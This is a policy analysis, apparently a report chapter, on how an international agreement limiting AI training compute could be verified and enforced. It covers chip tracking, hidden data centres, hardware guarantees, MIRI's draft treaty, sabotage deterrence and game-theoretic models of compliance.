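*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides checking such an agreement into three tasks. Inspectors have to check that monitored chips are used within the rules, follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and find any chips that members have hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the agreement forbids smaller amounts of computing.

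Monitored chips are the easiest to police. Inspectors can watch them with cameras, measure their power use and rerun some of the declared work. If doubts remain, they can have the chips switched off and check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this enough to prevent violations, because a complete shutdown would still work if everything else failed. But they assess only the methods' technical feasibility, and a government that expelled the inspectors could turn the chips back on.

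New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. About 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, members could halt production there. China is an exception because it has an emerging supply chain of its own, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, so tracking its chips would require inspectors inside Chinese factories.

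Chips that already exist are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research group, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming a company and 3.36 million to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace most of these too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

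Concentrated ownership of chips helps with detection. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But the count of missing chips could easily be too low. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* infers ownership from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and its figures for China leave out smuggled chips. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had located data centres housing only 15 percent of the total, although it had looked only for large ones.

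A million chips would be only about 5 percent of the world's stock, but the number matters more than the percentage because a violator just needs enough chips to complete a forbidden run.

### Finding a hidden data centre

Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts (MW), enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Data centres that large need distinctive cooling equipment, while smaller ones look more like ordinary commercial property. Koopmanschap and Barten take the figure from a single test of image-recognition software, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. They admit that this evidence is thin. Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites.

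There are also many more candidate sites at smaller sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, described in the original source as a likely undercount. The IAEA already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, so inspectors could plausibly visit all the large data centres. But between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 MW, enough to power about 100 H100-equivalents, and no arms control inspectorate has covered that many sites.

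These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide computing sites. If a government were, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Scher and Thiergart calculate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that a site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 MW.

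A government could instead spread its chips over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that this would take tens of thousands of installations, each needing visits from technicians, and that no government could be certain all the technicians would keep quiet. This is a good argument, but it does not establish how soon someone would talk. The Soviet biological weapons programme had tens of thousands of staff and ran for well over a decade before the 1989 defection.

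### Six ways to check what chips are doing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Any one of them, if fully developed, could in principle verify compliance alone, and using several would provide backup if one failed.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Usable soon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of its work | A state may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing | No |
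| Network taps | Devices copy the data that pass between chips and compare them with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | No |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power meters and similar devices estimate the total work, and trusted computers rerun parts of it | Unsolved technical problems | No |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Yes |
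| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully | Yes |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries may not believe the results | Yes |

The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. The other three could eventually be much more precise, but a determined state could probably defeat them until engineers do much more work on them. Scher and colleagues think that chip features good enough to use against a capable government are two to five years away. Current rules based on training compute rely on developers to report their own figures, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

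The layers may also be less independent than they look. Suppose whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence each had a 40 percent chance of exposing a secret project. If their failures were unrelated, the chance of at least one exposing it would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent. But a small, loyal and closely guarded staff would weaken all three at once, so the real figure would be lower.

Engineers have made progress on the technical layers, at least on paper. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes equipment that operators could add quickly to existing data centres. Taps would record the traffic, and computers supplied by each side would repeat some of the work to check it against the operator's declarations. Inspectors would need to repeat only a small share. If they reran one job in a thousand, chosen at random, a state that made 5,000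 false declarations would have less than a 1 percent chance of escaping every check (0.999^5000 ≈ 0.007).

But a match shows only that the operator described the work accurately. Someone still has to decide whether the agreement allowed that work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way for an operator to prove that no undeclared work ran on a known group of chips, and leaves that decision to others. None of these methods can detect work on chips that inspectors do not know about. The working draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* acknowledges this limit and treats hidden data centres as more a political problem than a technical one.

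### How long a forbidden run would take

For AI, the nearest equivalent of a nuclear programme's breakout time is how long a state would need to complete a training run above the limit. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 percent of their maximum. With N chips, the time in seconds to reach a limit of L FLOP is then

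L / (N × 10^15 × 0.4)

For 10,000 chips and a limit of 10^24, this gives 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. The table shows results for other numbers of chips and for a limit of 10^27.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 10–13 MW | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 month | 79 years |
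| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9.5 months | 790 years |
| 16 | 0.02 MW | 5 years | 5,000 years |

Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent use and a less precise number format that doubles the chip's speed, so they calculate that 16 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in only two years. On either estimate, the 16-chip rule makes the banned run impractical on a single unmonitored group. The rule does less to protect the limit on improving older models, because 16 chips at 40 percent use would reach 10^23 FLOP in about six months.

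The table's most worrying row is the one for 1,000 chips. A site of that size is far too small for satellites to find reliably, yet it could complete a banned run in a month. The six layers might not detect it either, because Baker and colleagues designed them for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for three months would perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the limit in MIRI's draft.

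A hidden site with 10,000 chips could finish in three days, but other governments would have longer than that to notice it, because somebody must first acquire the chips, build or convert the site and connect it to a power supply. Any of these steps might reveal the site. Governments would not have this extra time if the secret site already existed when the agreement began.

A government that openly seized a declared data centre would give almost no warning. With 100,000 chips, it would cross the limit in seven hours. Scher and colleagues consider the objection that keeping AI chips makes breakout too quick. They accept that if members dismantled the chips and the chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using existing AI, and say they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to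 enforce the agreement would stop a violator.

A state could cross the legal limit in seven hours, but it would need longer to build a dangerous system if the danger begins well above that limit. If the danger began at 10^26 FLOP, 100,000 chips would need about a month to reach it. If it began at 10^27, they would need more than nine months, which is close to the year that the 2015 deal gave governments in Iran's case. The further the limit is set below the dangerous level, the more time other states have to respond after a violation begins.

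### Why the limit would have to keep falling

Nobody knows how much computing power it takes to train a dangerous AI model. The IAEA can base its inspections on 8 kilograms of plutonium because physicists know roughly how much a bomb needs. Researchers cannot reliably predict what an AI model will be able to do before they train it, so the MIRI draft set a low limit as a precaution. Critics can fairly object that dozens of models had already passed that limit without causing a catastrophe.

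Cheating could become harder to detect because developers keep learning to do more with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two years from now about 1,100 chips could do what 10,000 can do today. A violator would then need only about a tenth of the computing power at which satellites can reliably detect a site today.

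Because of this trend, a project can also finish sooner by starting later. A group of 16 chips that started today would need five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. If its owner waited 18 months for better methods, the same result would take about a fifth of the computation, and the project would finish in under two and a half years, including the wait. Methods can also improve suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation required by a factor of about seven.

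For this reason, the MIRI draft also restricts research into better training methods and lets officials lower the limits. If the research ban worked, the fall would slow, since the past trend comes from years when thousands of researchers worked openly with plenty of chips. But ideas are much harder to inspect than chips. MIRI's researchers propose relying on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and hope that the number of people with the right skills, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands, is small enough to make this manageable.

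A limit on training also does not cover improvements that need no new training run. Models can often solve harder problems when given more computing time before answering, so AI could continue to become more capable even if every state complied with the agreement.

### Better monitoring and better spying

Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, doubts that better monitoring technology will necessarily make an agreement easier. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he imagines a modest deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between reassurance and exposure would apply to this deal, because the same data centre may serve businesses, spies and the armed forces.

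Daley adds that AI can make the trade-off worse over time. A simple record of when chips were busy might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing supply is, especially if a rival combines it with satellite images and job advertisements. The rival can also store the record and analyse it years later with a better AI system, so a cautious government shares less data. The other side is then less sure that the government is complying. Domestic opponents of the deal cite this doubt to demand stricter checks, which makes the first government even more afraid of spying.

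In the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They needed inspections because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each number was a political judgment about how much doubt to accept, not a scientific finding. The two sides also had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

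Daley shows how this cycle could happen but not how strong it would be. Better equipment can also make inspections less intrusive, as the factory sensor did in the INF negotiations. Daley wants something similar for AI, which he calls "filterability". The system would report whether a state complied without revealing much else, and the inspected state could check what information left the building. He says it is still conjecture whether this can be done against a hostile government.

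Daley's point about timing is harder to answer. If inspectors discover a forbidden run only after the developers have finished and copied the model, they have gained "information, not a warning". Other countries could see that the Soviet Union had dismantled its radar at Krasnoyarsk, but a trained model is a set of files, and nobody can prove that a government has deleted every copy. Existing inspection procedures are too slow to catch a run in time. A chemical weapons challenge inspection can involve a four-day wait, and 10,000 chips could finish a banned run in three days. Daley therefore recommends monitoring during training, rapid inspections, and consequences that members agree on in advance.

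### The case for optimism

Supporters of an agreement can point out that Daley's cycle depends on inspectors learning secrets, which cryptographers are trying to prevent. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A developer might use one to show that a training run stayed within the limit while keeping the model and its data private. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that this is possible even for the largest training runs. Such proofs currently take far more computation than the work they check, though inspectors might need them only for a random sample of that work. Cankaya's proposal would instead protect secrets by controlling what leaves the computers that repeat the work.

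These methods would weaken Daley's argument as it applies to declared data centres, where much of the spying would otherwise happen, but they would not help with hidden ones. Daley also points out that even with a cryptographic proof, a government would still have to decide how much remaining risk it should accept.

The concentrated chip supply is a better reason for optimism about hidden data centres. If inspectors tracked every new chip, a secret stock could not grow, and it would shrink as its chips wore out, usually within a few years. The search for hidden chips would therefore become a smaller task after the start of the agreement. This advantage would be partly offset if AI developers needed less computing power each year to get the same results, because even a shrinking stock could then become more useful.

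*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) concludes that workable methods exist for verifying some kinds of agreement, and that governments could reduce both the cost and the security risks by investing in them early. Early investment would help most with declared data centres, because engineers can test taps and sensors there before anyone signs a treaty. Delay makes the search for hidden chips harder, because inspectors may later have to find any chip sold before tracking begins.

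## What could be done to a state that breaks a limit on AI computing power

If inspectors caught a forbidden training run in time, other governments would still have to make the violator stop. They could cut off its supply of chips, disable the chips it already has, impose wider sanctions, sabotage its data centres or bomb them. Nobody has done any of this to enforce a treaty limit on computing power, so the evidence comes from export controls, engineering proposals and older treaties.

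### Cutting off the supply of chips

The mildest of these measures is to stop selling the violator chips. The supply depends on TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands, and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor (SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States). TSMC also joins the memory to the processor, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that no other company can do this at a comparable scale. Only a few governments would therefore need to cooperate in a cut-off, and each controls a step that the violator could not quickly replace.

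Cutting off a country's supply of AI chips does not affect the chips it already has. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a country with 10 percent of the world's AI computing power lost its supply while everyone else's total grew at that rate, its share would fall to about 4 percent after one year and under 2 percent after two. That would seriously hurt a country that wants to compete commercially. But a limit on training is a fixed number of operations, so the country could complete a forbidden run as quickly as before. The penalty would also be smaller under a strict agreement, because the violator would not fall behind if the other members had stopped expanding too.

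The closest thing to a test is the American effort to keep advanced AI chips from China, which began in 2022. It is imperfect because the United States is applying its own law and has changed its policy several times. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chip, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from an American think tank, estimates that the new rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

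The Commerce Department tightened the controls again on 16 November 2026. According to Zheng (2026), in the Chinese newspaper *Economic Observer*, data centres abroad now need a licence to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Without such a rule, a government could run a forbidden project on rented chips that never entered its territory. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Chip factories can no longer approve Chinese designs themselves by certifying that a chip has no more than 30 billion transistors. Within days, the share prices of several Chinese chip designers fell sharply, and there were unconfirmed reports that TSMC had suspended some Chinese orders. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. A cut-off can therefore disrupt new orders almost at once, even though it takes years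 to reduce the stock of chips already installed.

Smugglers weaken it further. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of the country's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an inference about what went undetected. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a gap in trade statistics that also suggests smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes prosecutions involving relabelled goods and companies that appeared legitimate.

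An agreement that allows only 16 unmonitored chips in one place could not work if chips were smuggled on this scale. A treaty might make smuggling harder, because the buyer's government would have promised to help stop it, but a government that had decided to break the treaty would help the smugglers instead.

A violator with its own chip industry could also replace some of its lost imports, but China's industry is still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the figure could stay around 1 percent through 2028 if Huawei used only Chinese memory. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing 2026) reports that no Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory in volume. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030, but expects Huawei's chips to still be three to four years behind Nvidia's.

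The controls may be speeding up China's efforts, as Zhang (2026) argues in the state-run newspaper article *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. Zhang reports that the memory maker CXMT earned seven times as much revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Part of that rise came from higher memory prices during a shortage, so it is weak evidence about the controls. Still, a country that expects to be cut off has an obvious reason to prepare.

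Chip denial is also difficult to use as a threat. In Miller's inequality, a penalty deters only if a government can expect to avoid it by complying. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it has little more to threaten. Selling H200s gives Washington a supply it could later cut off, but every chip it sells adds to the stock that would keep running afterwards.

### Enforcement built into the chips

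Some engineers want to solve the problem of installed chips by changing the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design, prepared for ARIA, a British government research agency. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor. Everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could track the AI chip's work and sign statements about it with a secret key.

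The guarantee processors in a data centre could combine their records into one statement, for example that a model took fewer than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact number. If someone tried to open an enclosure, sensors would trigger the erasure of the key. The same mechanism could blow tiny fuses in the AI chip, permanently disabling it.

A government could use this hardware only to prove compliance. The owner of the chips could still run anything, but could not produce valid proof after breaking the limit. Other states would then have to respond by some other means. Alternatively, the guarantee processor could block forbidden work, for instance by refusing any training run above the limit unless several governments had approved it. It could also shut the chip down unless a new licence or software update arrived regularly, perhaps every three months.

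Expiring licences would let other states disable a violator's chips without sending anyone into its territory. How fast this worked would depend on the licence period. A state that defected just after a three-month renewal could run 100,000 chips until the licences expired and perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 300 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Petrie and colleagues would let governments shorten the period if the danger grew. With very short licences, though, a technical fault or a diplomatic quarrel could shut down lawful services too.

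*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that an agreement would probably be more stable if chips proved compliance than if they blocked forbidden work. If one side stops supplying proof, the other notices and can abandon its own limits immediately. If the chips enforce the limits, a government that has secretly found a way around the locks can gain a lead while its rivals' chips still block the forbidden work.

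Aarne and Petrie also modelled when a government would want to defect. In a simplified version of their model, a government values winning an AI race at 1.5 times the present balance of power, has a 75 percent chance of winning if it defects first, and places no value on losing or on a catastrophe that ruins both sides. Before allowing for catastrophe, defection is worth 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 times the present balance. It becomes worse than complying if the chance of catastrophe is above about 11 percent, close to the 10 percent that Aarne and Petrie report. If the government valued winning at twice the present balance, the chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 33 percent. The agreement is therefore stable only if both governments take the danger seriously or see limited value in winning.

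A state that holds the chips could attack them in a laboratory until it learned to open the enclosure without setting off the sensors. Aarne and Petrie accept that early enclosures might not withstand a government with unrestricted access, so they still want inspectors to examine chips at random. A government might also report chips as lost, or start making chips without guarantee processors, although building a new stock would take long enough for other states to react.

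A state could also refuse the hardware from the start for fear of a hidden back door. This fear has some basis, since people have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. As one remedy, Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each chip two guarantee processors, one from each rival bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs disagree.

None of this would help much against a violation next year, because the chips now in use lack these enclosures. Governments would have to add them to existing chips or wait until chips built with them replace most of the stock. Scher and colleagues mention simpler options, such as letting American and Chinese officials install switches that could permanently shut down each other's data centres, or putting important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Either would work quickly. But governments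 increasingly rely on AI for their economies and armed forces, and few would let a rival switch it off during a crisis.

### What MIRI's draft allows after a breach

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains both limits and a procedure for disputes. A government that suspects another of a violation first asks it for an explanation. The accused government must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. If this does not settle the matter, the complaint goes to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council can demand extra monitoring, make the violator surrender chips, call for sanctions or recommend force.

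The Council can also order a challenge inspection, and the accused state must then admit inspectors within 24 hours. This is much faster than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but an inspection is also easier to block, because every Council member must agree to it. The United States or China could therefore prevent an inspection of its own data centres or those of a friendly state.

Article XII lets a single member act when the Council is deadlocked. If there is credible evidence that any state or group is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the limits, the member may take "Protective Actions" against it. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A member that uses force must explain its purpose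 publicly, identify its targets and state what would make it stop. It may not use the operation to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members agree not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action.

The main nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties do not give their members this kind of advance permission. Scher and colleagues argue that an explicit threat deters better and that written conditions make abuse less likely. The conditions also give a government a reason to give up its chips, if it expects an attack to end once it does. This improves on the treatment of Iraq in the 1990s, when Saddam Hussein had reason to think that sanctions would continue whatever he disclosed.

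But each attacker would decide for itself whether the evidence was credible. A government that wanted to cripple a rival's AI industry for commercial or military reasons could use this as an excuse to attack, and the Council could hardly condemn the attack if the attacker was one of its two founding members. The draft also cannot remove the legal rights of countries that never joined. It relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training an AI model is not normally one.

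Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the virus that damaged Iran's centrifuges, the bombing of Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These show that governments are willing to use sabotage and bombing, but are poor evidence that doing so restores compliance, because inspectors lost access in both countries after the bombing.

The draft also makes it harder to leave lawfully. A departing member must give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the NPT. During that year it must hand over or disable its monitored chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, and it remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards. On paper, this stops a state from building up a capability as a member and then withdrawing. A government that wanted to leave in order to train a forbidden model would not want to give up its chips first, so in practice the rule would serve as a warning. If the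 government did not hand over or disable its chips, other states would know early that its departure was dangerous.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that fear of sabotage could restrain states even without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, Schmidt is the former head of Google, and Wang founded the company Scale AI. In their view, if one country came close to building an AI that could dominate the others or escape control, its rivals would disable the project, and no country would try because it would expect this. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect states to break a moratorium that lacks verification and the threat of force.

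Hendrycks and his co-authors describe increasingly severe steps that rivals could take against an AI project. Spies first find out what the project is doing. Saboteurs may then corrupt its data or make its chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs badly. If that is not enough, the attackers can openly disrupt cooling systems or power plants by cyberattack, bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. A government could bury its data centre for protection, but they estimate that construction might take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened.

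Sabotage could stop a training run within hours if the attackers had already gained access. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that the threat works only while governments can see each other's projects and damage them. The paper adds that security would have to be good enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the models, yet weak enough to let foreign governments in. That is hard to achieve, because better defences against thieves also make a laboratory harder to sabotage. The paper rates the risk of war under this arrangement as high. Barnett and Scher work at MIRI and favour a negotiated halt, so they are not neutral judges of an alternative.

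Another weakness is that sabotage can be hard to attribute. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, and Hendrycks and his co-authors see this as useful cover for an attack. However, sabotage that looks like a software fault delays a project without deterring anyone. Mistaking a software fault for sabotage is more dangerous, because a government may then retaliate when nobody has attacked it. It may also retaliate against the wrong country.

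The most nervous rival could also start a conflict on its own. Suppose five rivals each have a 5 percent chance in a given year of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent. Inspections could lower that chance, and Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to demand them under threat of sabotage. But a government that feared attack might refuse inspectors, as Iran has.

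Bombing could do more lasting damage to an AI programme than it did to Iran's enrichment programme. Iran makes its own centrifuges, while most countries could not replace destroyed AI chips once suppliers had cut them off. A strike and a supply cut-off would therefore each make the other more effective. But the government might move some of its chips before a strike, and a copy of a finished model could survive. Civilians may also depend on the data centre or power plant that is bombed. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend building large data centres far from cities. This would reduce casualties, but not the risk that a nuclear-armed government would treat the strike as the start of a war.

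### Fear of conflict and the payoff from racing

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful that states would comply without anyone using force. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence usually assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would then be self-defeating. A rival would have good reason to attack before the project succeeded. An AI that could defeat a superpower would also threaten its builders if they lost control of it, and the few people in charge of it could seize power at home. Katzke and Futerman think that once political leaders understood this, fear of conflict "may be enforcement enough".

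They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. In their numerical example, both states get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Let q be the chance that the other state holds back, and let R be the payoff from racing alone, so that R is 2 in this example. Holding back is worth 10q, and racing is worth Rq + (1 − q). Holding back is therefore the better choice if

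q > 1/(11 − R)

as long as R is below 10. With R = 2, a government needs only about 11 percent confidence in its rival, so quite modest inspections would do. The table shows what happens if racing alone is more attractive.

| Payoff from racing alone, R | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 percent |
| 6 | 20 percent |
| 9 | 50 percent |
| 12 | no level is enough |

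A leader who thinks AI is decisive and easy to control will give R a high value. If R is above 10, that leader prefers to race even when certain that the rival will not, so better inspections cannot make the agreement hold. Other states would have to make racing less attractive by threatening either harsh penalties or sabotage that would probably stop the project.

A leader who thinks AI is decisive but likely to escape its builder's control will give R a much lower value. Other states then need to threaten less and reassure more, since the main reason to cheat is the fear that another state already has. If leaders think AI is useful but not decisive, ordinary sanctions might outweigh the gain from cheating, but other governments would also have less reason to bear the cost of imposing them.

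Fear of the technology does not guarantee restraint. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they build it. Someone can easily believe that AI is both decisive and dangerous. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and he has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent.

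Katzke and Futerman's argument also relies on force more than it appears to. Fear of conflict restrains a government only if it expects its rivals to attack, so some states would have to be able and willing to attack. The argument is a more persuasive reason for the United States and China to negotiate than for them to leave enforcement out of the agreement.

### Three kinds of violator

A small country without a powerful ally would be the easiest to stop. It would import nearly all its chips, so suppliers could cut it off at once, and foreign companies could also stop renting it computing power. Like the countries that Miller found most responsive to threats of sanctions, it would depend on the states making the threat. Scher and colleagues would also offer members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which they could lose by breaking the limit. A small country would be harder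 to stop if it had gathered several thousand chips before anyone objected. It could finish a training run just above MIRI's limit within a couple of weeks, faster than sanctions usually take effect, so other states might have to choose between using force and accepting the result.

A violator with a powerful protector could keep receiving chips, or rent them from the protector's companies. The protector might veto sanctions in the Security Council. If the protector were the United States or China, it could also block a challenge inspection under MIRI's draft. Article XII would still let another member attack the violator, but that member would risk a conflict with the protector.

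A state that broke the limit while a powerful ally protected it would be in a position like Syria's under Russian protection. The cases may differ, because Assad's chlorine attacks did not endanger Russia, whereas a superintelligence that nobody could control would endanger the protector as much as anyone else. A protector that believed this would have its own reason to stop its client. One that thought AI was controllable might see the client as a convenient place for a project in which it could deny involvement.

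No third country could force the United States or China to comply, and the two have unequal means of pressuring each other. The United States and its partners control most of the chip supply chain, although they already use much of that leverage against China. China could withhold rare earths and other minerals, but this would not quickly affect the chips that American companies already own. It could also threaten the factories in Taiwan that those companies depend on, but carrying out that threat would mean war.

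Either government could respond to the other's violation by resuming its own training. As Iklé warned, this threat deters poorly if the violator has gained a lead. It works best when each side notices a breach within days and has kept enough chips and researchers to catch up. That is a reason to keep monitored data centres in working order, as MIRI's draft does, even though a violator could then also move faster.

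### What existing proposals provide

Researchers have published much more detail on detecting violations than on responding to them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the technical measures in eight proposals from 2024 and 2025. Seven included on-site inspectors, but only four included a switch for disabling chips and three included limits on exporting AI chips. The comparison left out political penalties, so it does not show how many proposals include plans for sanctions or force.

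Of the proposals described above, only MIRI's draft has a full sequence of steps from a complaint to military action. Aarne and Petrie expect states to punish a breach of a proof-based agreement through other channels, probably including an end to their own compliance, but do not specify a procedure. A shorter public appeal in late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it, but included no plan for enforcing the ban.

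Governments have mostly pursued other aims. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they set no limit on computing power and no penalty. The same year, an advisory commission to the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as humans. Companies that break the American controls of November 2026 can face prosecution. But the controls restrict what China can obtain and do not limit what American companies may train, so China has made no promise under them that it could break.

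Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to accept a halt, so they outlined a gradual route to their treaty. It begins with joint declarations, then adds confidential exchanges about data centres and advance notice of large training runs, and sets binding limits only in the third stage. The first two stages list no penalties, so a government that broke its word during them would risk little more than losing the information it received in return.
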